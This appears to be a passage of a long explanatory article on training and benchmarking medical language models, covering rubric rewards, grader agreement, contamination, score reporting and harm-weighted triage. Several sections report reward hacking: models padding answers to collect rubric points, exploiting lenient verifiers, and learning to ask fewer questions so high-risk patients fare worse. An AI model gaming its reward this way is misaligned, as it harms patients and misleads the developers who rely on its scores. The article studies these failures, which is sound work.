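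The method of combining points therefore matters as much as the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives credit for avoiding a negative criterion and divides by all the points, here 28. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria and awarding a group's points only if the response satisfies every criterion in it. In the last column below, the urgent-care and dose criteria form one group worth 18 points, and the other three form a group worth 10.

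| Response | Usual score | Credit for avoidance | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care warning only | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Home care only | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Home care and an unsafe dose | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

Only the grouped version puts the warning ahead of the home-care advice. But if a response has already missed the warning, this version adds no further penalty for an unsafe dose.

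### How well graders and physicians agree

Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. In HealthBench's own validation, two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, and the model grader agreed with a physician in the same range, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for criteria met and not met. It is about as good as another physician, but that is a low standard for a reward.

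The same study analysed 60,896 physician judgments to find where the disagreement comes from. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, so replacing the strictest or most lenient graders would do little to reduce the disagreement. Most of the variation (81.8%) remained at the level of the individual case.

Agreement is much higher on clearer material. Physicians in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* agreed almost perfectly on 197 HealthBench items (kappa 0.897), and GPT-4.1 matched their verdict on 95.9% of them. The researchers had first discarded five items with conflicting rubrics. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, physicians tended to disagree about plausible responses that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients should not take a drug.

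Grading with a rubric still works better than asking a model for an overall grade. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), rubric scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a language model grading without the rubric. But the grader's macro-F1 on individual criteria was 0.76, below the 0.89 between humans.

### What models learn from rubric rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubric scores as training rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The procedure is the same as in RLVR, except that a judge checks the response against each criterion and GRPO uses the total as the reward. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score.

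Models trained on the total rubric score learn to pad their answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician criteria that the model never trained on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

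| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum, the model's answers were four times as long. The model replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the drop.

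The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that errors can also come from the verifier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then had three stronger models check every criterion for which Qwen had newly earned credit. All three rejected 39% of this new credit at the first check and 65% by the end of training. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied what was required. With a stronger verifier, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

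A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other faults. The three strong models chose the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

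Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to missing penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. The second paper's results don't rule out either explanation. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but none of the rubric rewards in the table restored it to the untrained model's level. Training the model to imitate good responses from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Language models judged the responses in both studies, so it is still unknown how clinicians would rank them.

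### Rewarding a whole consultation

A rubric for one response cannot show whether a model asks the right questions before it gives advice. Training on whole consultations requires a patient who answers, and developers use another language model to play the patient. In *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the Chinese company Baichuan reports that small patient simulators volunteered facts, contradicted their own records or ended the conversation at the wrong time. To address this, it built a simulator with separate parts that check facts against the patient's record, control the patient's manner and decide when to stop. The successor, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), combines rubrics with fact checking and sometimes has the patient interrupt with a question.

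A simulated patient who gives away the diagnosis makes the reward too easy to earn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* avoids this with a rule-based simulator that only reveals whether a requested finding is present. Each case has a hidden level of risk, and the model asks questions until it commits to an action. The reward is:

*R* = *U* − 0.03 × *n*

*U* is the value of the chosen action for that patient, from a table the researchers wrote, and *n* is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90, chosen after three questions, earns 0.81. Because the rules are known, a program can work out the best possible sequence of questions for comparison.

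The study compared this final-outcome reward with one that also gives credit for each question that reduces uncertainty about the patient's risk. All tests used the final-outcome reward alone. One task was to diagnose chest or abdominal pain. Another was to decide whether to renew a prescription for anti-inflammatory painkillers or a group of blood pressure drugs, both of which call for attention to kidney function. The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma.

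| Task | Training | Average reward | Reward in high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis | Final outcome | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnosis | Credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Renewal | SFT only | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Renewal | SFT, then final outcome | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Renewal | SFT, then credit for questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

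In the renewal task, the SFT model had learned to ask careful questions, and reinforcement learning then taught it to ask fewer. Going from 2.8 to 1.3 questions reduced the penalty for questions by 0.045 per case. The reward in high-risk cases fell by 0.163, but only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so this lowered the average reward by 0.02. Because the smaller penalty outweighed that loss, training favoured a model that did worse for the patients most likely to come to harm.

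The study warns that a model could silently skip a kidney check in this way, but its averages include all types of questions, so they do not show how often that happened. It also lists allergies as something to check before prescribing, but reports no separate result for them.

Credit for questions helped in diagnosis but not in renewals. The test had only two high-risk cases, so the evidence for diagnosis is weak where it matters most. The result for the 35 moderate-risk cases is more reliable. With the final-outcome reward, the model found a near-ideal course of action at least once in 12 attempts for 38% of these cases. Credit for questions raised this to 67%, though the model still asked about half as many questions as the best possible sequence contains.

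The credit also has to be the right size. In a third task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units. The study multiplied this reduction by a chosen weight to set the credit. At a weight of 0.03, the credit was 0.01, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking a question, and the model asked only 1.2 questions on average. At 0.1, the credit just offset the penalty and the model asked 2.7, close to the ideal. At 0.2, it asked 4.1, and its average reward fell. A developer would have trouble finding the right weight without a simulator that provides the ideal number of questions.

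### What a richer reward costs

| Reward | Work per response | Agreement among experts | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | One comparison | Physicians rejected 2.9% of MedQA's reference answers | Guess, or give a vague answer |
| Steps | A check of every step, sometimes with searches | 84.7% on planted errors | Leave out steps the checker does not miss |
| Rubric | About ten criteria for a HealthBench conversation | 55% to 75% on HealthBench | Add whatever earns points |
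| Consultation | A simulated patient and several turns | Not measured; the researchers set the values | Ask too few questions, or too many |

With ten criteria per question and a separate call for each, one training pass through 20,000 questions requires 1.6 million verdicts instead of 160,000. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the number of calls by having the judge mark all the criteria at once.

Scoring errors are also harder to correct when the reward covers more than a final answer. A physician can check a suspect MedCalc-Bench answer by redoing the calculation and correct the key if needed, but when two physicians disagree about whether a response explained the danger signs clearly enough, there may be no correct verdict to record. A developer then cannot tell whether a five-point gain reflects better advice or a closer fit to the judge's scoring patterns.

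Developers who train on something else can still use fixed-answer questions to check their models. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed rubrics raised coverage by more than five points but lowered the model's MedQA score from 65.2% to 62.6%. Training on the rewritten groups of criteria left the MedQA score almost unchanged at 65.1%. The drop on MedQA was a sign of a problem that did not appear in the rubric score, although it could not show that the answers had become padded.

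## Reporting a benchmark score and reading one

In September 2026, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, announced that its new model, Darwin, had achieved a perfect score on MedQA. The company says Darwin is the first AI model to do so, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly. On the same questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. Only institutional partners and researchers can use Darwin so far, so the result is hard for outsiders to check.

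### Two, five and six errors

Scores this close to 100% are easier to compare as counts of errors:

| Model | Right answers | Errors | 95% range for accuracy | Chance of so one-sided a result if the model is as good as Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 660 | 0 | 99.4% to 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 658 | 2 | 98.9% to 99.96% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 655 | 5 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 654 | 6 | 98.0% to 99.7% | 3% |

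A perfect score leaves some uncertainty about a model's true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of making no errors in 660 questions is (1 − *p*)⁶⁶⁰. This chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% range, when *p* is 0.56%. Darwin's result is therefore consistent with any true error rate from zero to about one question in 180.

The last column compares the models question by question. Darwin and Claude Fable 5 gave different results on only two questions, and Darwin was right on both. If two equally good models differed on two questions, the same model would be right on both half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. The evidence that Darwin beats the other two models is stronger but still modest, especially since making three comparisons raises the chance of a lucky result. The four models' results differ on at most 13 of the 660 questions.

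### From 1,273 questions to 660

OpenEvidence excluded some of the 1,273 questions in the English MedQA test set, then reviewed every question that any evaluated model had missed. It ended up with 660 questions, a 48% reduction. The physicians in Saab and colleagues' study faulted only 7.4% of the same test set, or at most 20.9% under a looser rule.

Reviewing only the questions a model missed raises its score, even if the reviewers judge each one fairly. They excuse a miss when the reference answer is wrong, but they never see the questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the reference, so those still count as correct.

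An invented example shows how errors in the answer key can affect a score. A model answers 700 questions, and 20 of its answers differ from the key. On 15 of those the key is wrong and the model is right, and the other five are real errors. The model also gives the key's wrong answer on 12 of the 680 questions scored as correct, so it actually answers 683 of the 700 correctly.

| Treatment of the questions | Score |
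|---|---|
| No review | 680/700 = 97.1% |
| Review the misses and delete the 15 faulty questions | 680/685 = 99.3% |
| The same, but the reviewers also delete three of the five real errors as "ambiguous" | 680/682 = 99.7% |
| Review every question and correct the key | 683/700 = 97.6% |

The example may be too favorable to the model, because Med-Gemini matched the answer key on roughly four in five of the questions that Saab and colleagues' physicians found faulty. The third row is the greater danger in practice. Reviewers who know that a strong model rejected the reference answer will look for reasons to agree with the model, and many exam questions have a second defensible answer.

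A fairer review would mix missed questions with an equal number that the models got right, without telling the reviewers which are which. The developer could then publish the list of deleted questions and each model's score on all 1,273. A perfect score on the full set would be suspicious, because if 2.9% of the reference answers are wrong, as Saab and colleagues estimated, a model would have to give about 37 wrong answers to match them all.

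### Where scores stand in late 2026

Scores on the full MedQA stopped rising some time ago. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran 95 models and configurations and then archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI's o1 is still first on the final leaderboard (Vals AI, *MedQA*, April 2026) with 96.5%, well over a year after its release. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro follow with 96.4% each, and the top ten are within 0.7 points of each other. Errors in the answer key probably explain the plateau, since they would limit even a model with perfect medical knowledge to about 97%.

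Small differences between MedQA leaderboards mean little. OpenAI's o1-preview scores 93.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard, while Zuo and colleagues cite 96% for it. Vals AI drew its 2,000 questions at random from the whole dataset. The English test set has only 1,273 questions, so at least 727 must come from elsewhere in MedQA, probably from the part that developers use for training.

Scores on MedXpertQA have more room to improve, and they have risen quickly. In January 2025, o1 scored 44.67% on the text questions in Zuo and colleagues' own tests. By April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 78.2%, according to Wizwand's *Text evaluation on MedXpertQA Text Only*, a page that collects published results.

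Another page on the same site, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on MedXpertQA Expert 2450*, lists several models twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro has scores of 72% and 58.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 66% and 55.8%. The gaps are similar, which suggests two different test set-ups rather than chance. LLM Stats ranks Meta's Muse Spark first with 78.4% on "MedXpertQA", a name that covers both the text and the image questions. All nine results there come from the models' developers.

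Warner and colleagues rank models on Medmarks, a suite of 30 benchmarks, by a weighted mean win rate, which compares each model with the others tested. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.663, ahead of GPT-5.1 (0.640) and Grok 4 (0.634). On the open-ended benchmarks, which LLM judges score, GPT-5.2 led with 0.639 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came eighth with 0.471. A developer who chose the top model on the checkable benchmarks would therefore have picked one that the judges rated as mediocre on open-ended answers.

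Warner and colleagues also report average scores across 71 configurations of 61 models: 78.4% on MedQA, 65.6% on MedMCQA, 43.9% on MedCalc-Bench and about 24% on MedXpertQA. Many of the models are small, and the averages are far below the best models' scores.

The newest models have been scored mainly on other medical tests. On a benchmark of long, fragmented medical records, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 41.7%. The benchmark also scores accuracy, where the best model reaches 98.9%, and completeness, where the best reaches 64.8%. Because these three scores differ so much, a headline that quoted only one could mislead readers about how well the models perform.

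### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. It raises the score without making the model better at new cases. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the test and gets a share *a* of unfamiliar questions right, then:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model that answers 80% of new questions correctly and has memorised 30% of the test scores 86%.

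MedQA has been public since 2020, and Vals AI notes that models may have trained on it. OpenEvidence made the same complaint after a *Nature Medicine* study found that general models beat its product on licensing exam questions. Gemini scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes the company's reply that other models "have seen the questions–and answers!" If that objection is sound, it applies equally to Darwin's perfect score, unless OpenEvidence can show that Darwin had not seen the questions and answers.

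The simplest test for contamination is to search the training data for text from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues looked for overlaps of 64 consecutive characters when they trained HuatuoGPT-o1. This finds straightforward copies but has several weaknesses:

- Rewording defeats it. One changed word in every 64 characters is enough to hide a copied question, and a translation shares almost no text with the original.
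- It can't match short questions. A MedMCQA question averages about 13 tokens, which is often fewer than 64 characters.
- It can flag unrelated questions. The stock exam phrase "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management" has 70 characters.
- It covers only the data that the developer can search. Chen and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, and screening their own 40,000 questions could not remove anything that Meta had used to train it.

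Another test prompts the model with the first half of a question. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. Failure is only weak evidence that the text was absent, because a model can learn to associate a certain kind of patient with a certain answer without being able to recite the question.

Faulty questions can also reveal memorisation. The MedQA question about a woman's nails, for example, cannot be answered because its photograph is missing. A model that consistently picks the keyed answer to such questions was probably trained on the answer key. The test needs many faulty questions because a model can get one right by chance.

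The rewording of MedXpertQA's questions gave some protection when the benchmark first appeared, but the reworded questions have themselves been public since January 2025.

Testing models on new questions is the most direct check for memorisation. Mercor, a company with a commercial interest in selling private test sets, compared models' scores on the public image questions from MedXpertQA with their scores on 200 held-out questions from its own extended version. The last column shows how much of the public test each model would have to have memorised to explain the whole difference, calculated with the formula above.

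| Model | Public questions | Held-out questions | Drop in points | Share memorised, if that explains the whole drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% | 14.8 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 15.7 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% | 20.8 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 12.1 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 60.8% | 15.9 | 41% |

Memorisation on that scale is possible, but Mercor's questions may also be harder. Harder questions would lower every model's score, so comparing the drops across models is more informative than looking at the size of each drop. Gemini 3.7 Flash was first on the public questions by almost four points and third on the new ones, which would be consistent with it being more familiar with the public set. But with only 200 questions, each held-out score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the order of the five models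 could easily change on another 200.

A stronger design would have the same examiners write all the questions to the same specification, publish half and keep the other half private. Clinicians who had seen neither half could confirm that the two were equally difficult. The private half would still become less useful with repeated use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer.

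### Supplying the formula

An accurate score, free of contamination, can still measure something other than what readers assume. In March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe tested this on MedCalc-Bench by adding the calculator's formula or scoring rules to each question. The model still had to find the patient's values in the note and do the arithmetic. A third version also gave step-by-step guidance on choosing the values.

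| Prompt | GLM-4.6V, 1,100 questions | GLM-4.7, 275 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and note only | 51.9% | 36.0% |
| With the formula | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| With the formula and guidance | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Both are mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. With the formula, they scored higher than the best published result from reinforcement learning (74.0%) and Ye and colleagues' small model after training on their new key (71.4%). The guidance made almost no difference.

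The result is not directly comparable with those from reinforcement learning, because the trained models had to recall the formulas and their scores come from different versions of the benchmark with different answer keys. But it does show that much of the training may have gone into teaching formulas that a developer could have put in the prompt.

The 30-point gain for GLM-4.6V is also uncertain. Both models could run Python code, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used Python for some of the arithmetic even without the formula. That would explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7, by 16 points on the plain questions. GLM-4.7's score of 36.0% is probably the better baseline, since it is close to 34.8%, the best direct-prompting result on a Stanford University leaderboard. The formula raised GLM-4.7's score by almost 50 points, although easier use of Python may account for part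 of that gain.

With the formula supplied, the remaining errors were mainly imprecise arithmetic and wrong values taken from the note. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that arithmetic accounts for about 5 to 13 points and wrong values for about 3 to 5. An example from the original prompt, without the formula, shows how a model can pick the wrong value. The note describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The formula for creatinine clearance multiplies 140 minus his age by his weight, then divides by 72 times the creatinine:

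(140 − 51) × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 30.3

GLM-4.7 used the earlier value, which doubles the result to 60.6. That mistake could lead a doctor to give this man the wrong dose of a drug. But the reference answer depends on the convention that the values should come from the first emergency visit or hospital admission, which the original prompt does not mention.

To find out how much of the remaining error came from the benchmark, Krohn-Grimberghe took the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had missed with guidance and gave them to GPT-5.2-Thinking, which had search and other tools. It solved 140 of them. A manual check of the other 58 attributed 29 to the model and 19 to the answer key or the scoring, and left 10 undecided. Adding the 140 to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 94.7%, or 97.4% if the 19 and the 10 also count as correct.

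Those totals assume GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved all 902 questions the weaker model got right. If it had missed 3% of them, the lower figure would be 92.3%. Counting a question as solved if either model solved it is a form of taking the best of two attempts.

Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mostly tests memory for formulas and precise arithmetic, and recommends supplying the formula and scoring the extracted values separately from the final result. Supplying the formula is closer to practice, since doctors use calculators for these sums. The original format is still relevant to a chatbot without search or a calculator, because a user who asks it for a kidney score is unlikely to paste in the equation. A developer can report scores with and without the formula, since the difference shows how much the model would gain from a lookup tool.

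### Changing the question to test the reasoning

Another way to investigate a score is to alter the questions and check whether the model's answers change as they should. In one common version, the tester replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the answer should then choose this new option, while one that picks the most familiar-looking option will choose another. Models did worse after such changes in both *None of the Above, Less of the Right* and Lasik and colleagues' Polish study.

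Longer reasoning may not improve accuracy on every benchmark. When Warner and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, accuracy improved on every benchmark in Medmarks except PubMedQA and a set of "none of the above" questions.

The test also has a weakness. Exam questions often ask for the best of the options listed, so deleting the best one makes the second-best option the best answer left. In the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, removing nitrofurantoin leaves ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. A model asked for the best treatment might reasonably choose ceftriaxone, which doctors do use in pregnancy, but under the altered key that choice would count as a failure of reasoning.

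To reduce this problem, clinicians can first check that every remaining option is clearly wrong. Testers can also run a control in which "none of the other answers" replaces a wrong option instead of the right one. If accuracy drops there as well, the phrase itself is causing errors.

Smaller changes to the questions also affect scores. Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, which should make no difference. On M-ARC, a small set of medical reasoning questions, Grok 4's scores varied by 11 points between runs with shuffled options but by only 2 when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 5 and 3 points. Shuffling the options in MedBullets and adding a fifth to the original four lowered scores, most of all for small models.

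Vals AI added racial stereotypes to MedQA questions in ways meant to keep the right answer the same. None of the more than 15 models tested did better with the added text. Scores fell by a statistically significant amount for all five racial groups with o1, which led the leaderboard, and with Llama 3.1 70B. The test did not compare the stereotypes with neutral text of the same length, so part of the drop may come from the distraction of extra text rather than the stereotypes.

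One published example is also less clear than it seems. A model chose a vitamin D test for a tired Black woman, citing her skin colour. The answer key listed a liver enzyme test to follow up a raised alkaline phosphatase, but many laboratories would consider her level of 100 normal.

The most prominent study of this type is *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. It stress-tested models on medical questions that combine text and images. The cardiologist Eric Topol, one of the researchers, wrote in a post that the models are "not ready." Topol (2026) lists faulty reasoning, inappropriate shortcuts and hallucinations as the main problems.

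The models Topol names, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were old by the time the study appeared. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.2% on MedQA and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.9%, so a failure by the older model is poor evidence about the newer one. But a higher score on ordinary questions does not show that a newer model has stopped using shortcuts. The much newer models in Mercor's comparison all did at least 12 points worse on unfamiliar questions.

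Rerunning the test on current models is therefore more useful than arguing about dates. Each model should get both the original and the altered questions, because the drop in score from the original to the altered questions is the evidence of a shortcut. A new model could score higher than the old ones on the altered questions and still have just as large a drop.

### What a report should state

Publication can take longer than a model stays current, so readers often have to rely on a developer's announcement or a leaderboard. Either is much more useful if it includes the following:

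1. The question set and its version. The name of an exam is not enough. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported an earlier perfect score, on the US licensing exam that MedQA's questions imitate, and it is easy to confuse with Darwin's. Versions of a suite differ as well. In Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, Grok 4 had a win rate of 0.656, just behind GPT-5.1 in first place. In the later version, with more benchmarks and models, it had 0.634.

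2. Exclusions. The report should give the number of questions removed at each step, the reasons, and whether the reviewers knew which ones the models had missed. It should also give the score on the full set.

3. The answer format and the prompt, including the number and order of the options. Warner and colleagues found that their early grading program marked right answers wrong when models ignored the required format. Vals AI lists Cohere's Command R+ at 2.65% on MedQA, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The company describes extra steps to recover badly formatted answers, but the program evidently still failed to read most of them.

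4. The verifier, with its version, matching rule and measured error rates. Warner and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to grade HealthBench because GPT-4.1, the recommended grader, was slow and expensive. This is a sensible economy, but it means their scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard grader.

5. Tools and settings. Search, code and a supplied formula can each change a score, and so can the reasoning mode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.9% on Vals AI's test with extended thinking and 93.2% without it. The limit on response length matters for models that reason at length. One model in Medmarks ran into the limit of 32,000 tokens in 13% of its responses.

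6. Attempts. A blind guesser among four options scores 25% on one attempt, but 58% if any of three attempts may count. The report should say whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best attempt, and whether anyone repeated the test after seeing a result. OpenEvidence raised this issue itself in July 2026, when a rival, Doximity, came first on a benchmark of patient harm. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Fortune (2026) that a rigorous method "does not allow AIs with perfect memories to ask for 're-tests.'"

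7. An interval, and a test of each difference the report relies on. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* does this well. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but the page states that there is no clear leader, because four other models are statistically level with it. Of the 190 possible pairs of models, 140 differ by more than chance would explain, or 86 under a stricter method that allows for the choice of medical conditions in the test. The same caution applies to MedCalc-Bench, where many questions share one calculator and a model tends to get them right or wrong together.

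8. Overlap with training data. The developer should say when the questions became public, whether the model trained on other questions from the same source, and how anyone looked for copies. "No overlap found" means little without the method and the data searched.

Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* covers most of these points in a few lines per benchmark. For MedXpertQA's image questions, it describes a set of 200 questions with five options each, a program that reads the chosen letter, and a score averaged over three runs. It also notes how the prompt differs from the original. It does not cover uncertainty intervals or contamination.

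A full statement need not be long. An invented one for MedQA might read:

> We tested the model on all 1,273 questions in the original release of the MedQA English test set, with the four options in their original order. The model had one attempt per question, no tools, and maximum reasoning effort. A program compared the option letter with the key. The model got 1,222 questions right (96.0%, with a 95% range of 94.8% to 96.9%). Three physicians, who did not know how any model had answered, then reviewed every question and removed 94. The model got 1,150 of the remaining 1,179 right (97.5%). We trained it on the MedQA training set. The test questions have been public since 2020, and we could not search the base model's training data for them.

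## What right-or-wrong scoring leaves out of patient care

A model gets full marks for answering "nitrofurantoin" to a question about a pregnant woman with a bladder infection, even without advising her to come back if she develops a fever. Right-or-wrong scoring also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, including "I can't tell from this."

### When the best reply is no answer

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or no answer scores 0, the model scores *p* on average by answering and 0 by declining. It therefore always scores better on average by guessing, even when *p* is 1%.

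A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 only if:

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a skipped question earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 25%. A blind guess among four options therefore gains nothing on average. The threshold rises to 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

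The same choice affects training with GRPO. Suppose that three of eight responses are right, three are wrong and two decline to answer:

| Response | Advantage without a penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.29 | +0.98 |
| Wrong | −0.77 | −1.26 |
| Declines to answer | −0.77 | +0.42 |

Without a penalty, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as a wrong diagnosis. Adding the penalty makes training reinforce declining, because the model's answers are right only half the time, below the 75% threshold. A developer can avoid negative rewards and get the same advantages by using rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Either way, training can reinforce declining only if the model occasionally declines at the start.

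A threshold also helps only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct about 75% of the time. Chatbots' confidence can be badly calibrated. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 responses, including all 23 in which they failed to recognise an emergency, so the ratings would not have helped a user spot these failures.

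That study compares finished products, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence. It might have, because a reward based only on the answer doesn't encourage accurate confidence ratings. Researchers could test this directly by collecting the same model's confidence ratings before and after reinforcement learning and comparing both sets with its accuracy.

A developer could also subtract from the reward the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). On average, this penalty is smallest when the stated confidence matches the model's actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

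### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a needless trip to hospital as one error each. In this invented example, 1,000 patients write to a clinic and 50 of them need emergency care:

| Model | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 96% | 500 |
| B | 2 | 98 | 90% | 146 |
| Sends nobody | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,200 |
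| Sends everybody | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

The harm score counts a needless referral as 1 and a missed emergency as 24, the ratio of severe to mild harm in NOHARM, a safety benchmark. Model A is more accurate than model B but does over three times as much harm. Model B does less harm whenever a missed emergency is counted as more than 4.3 times as bad as a needless referral. With a weight of 24, a model should send a patient to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above 1/25, or 4%.

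Two tests show the same thing with real products. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 patient descriptions and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race or whether relatives played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels: stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C) or go to the emergency department (D). Jia, Omar and colleagues then used the same 960 prompts to test OpenEvidence in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (2026).

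Half of the prompts described cases with a single right level:

| Result | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right level, out of 480 | 318 (66.3%) | 320 (66.7%) |
| Emergencies rated as less urgent, out of 64 | 33 (51.6%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| Home-care cases rated as more urgent | 64.8% | 68.0% |

ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence are almost equally accurate, but ChatGPT Health missed four times as many emergencies. OpenEvidence's accuracy is 66.7% when 31 refusals are counted as errors. Jia and colleagues leave refusals out, which gives 71.3%. All refusals, in these cases and the less clear-cut ones, were on non-urgent prompts that gave symptoms but no test results, where asking for more evidence may be reasonable.

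The 51.6% miss rate comes from 64 responses to four descriptions of two conditions, so it is not a general rate of missed emergencies. An asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it does badly when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

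The mix of cases also affects what an accuracy figure means. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89.1% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A rule that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50% on these cases and 5% in the invented clinic.

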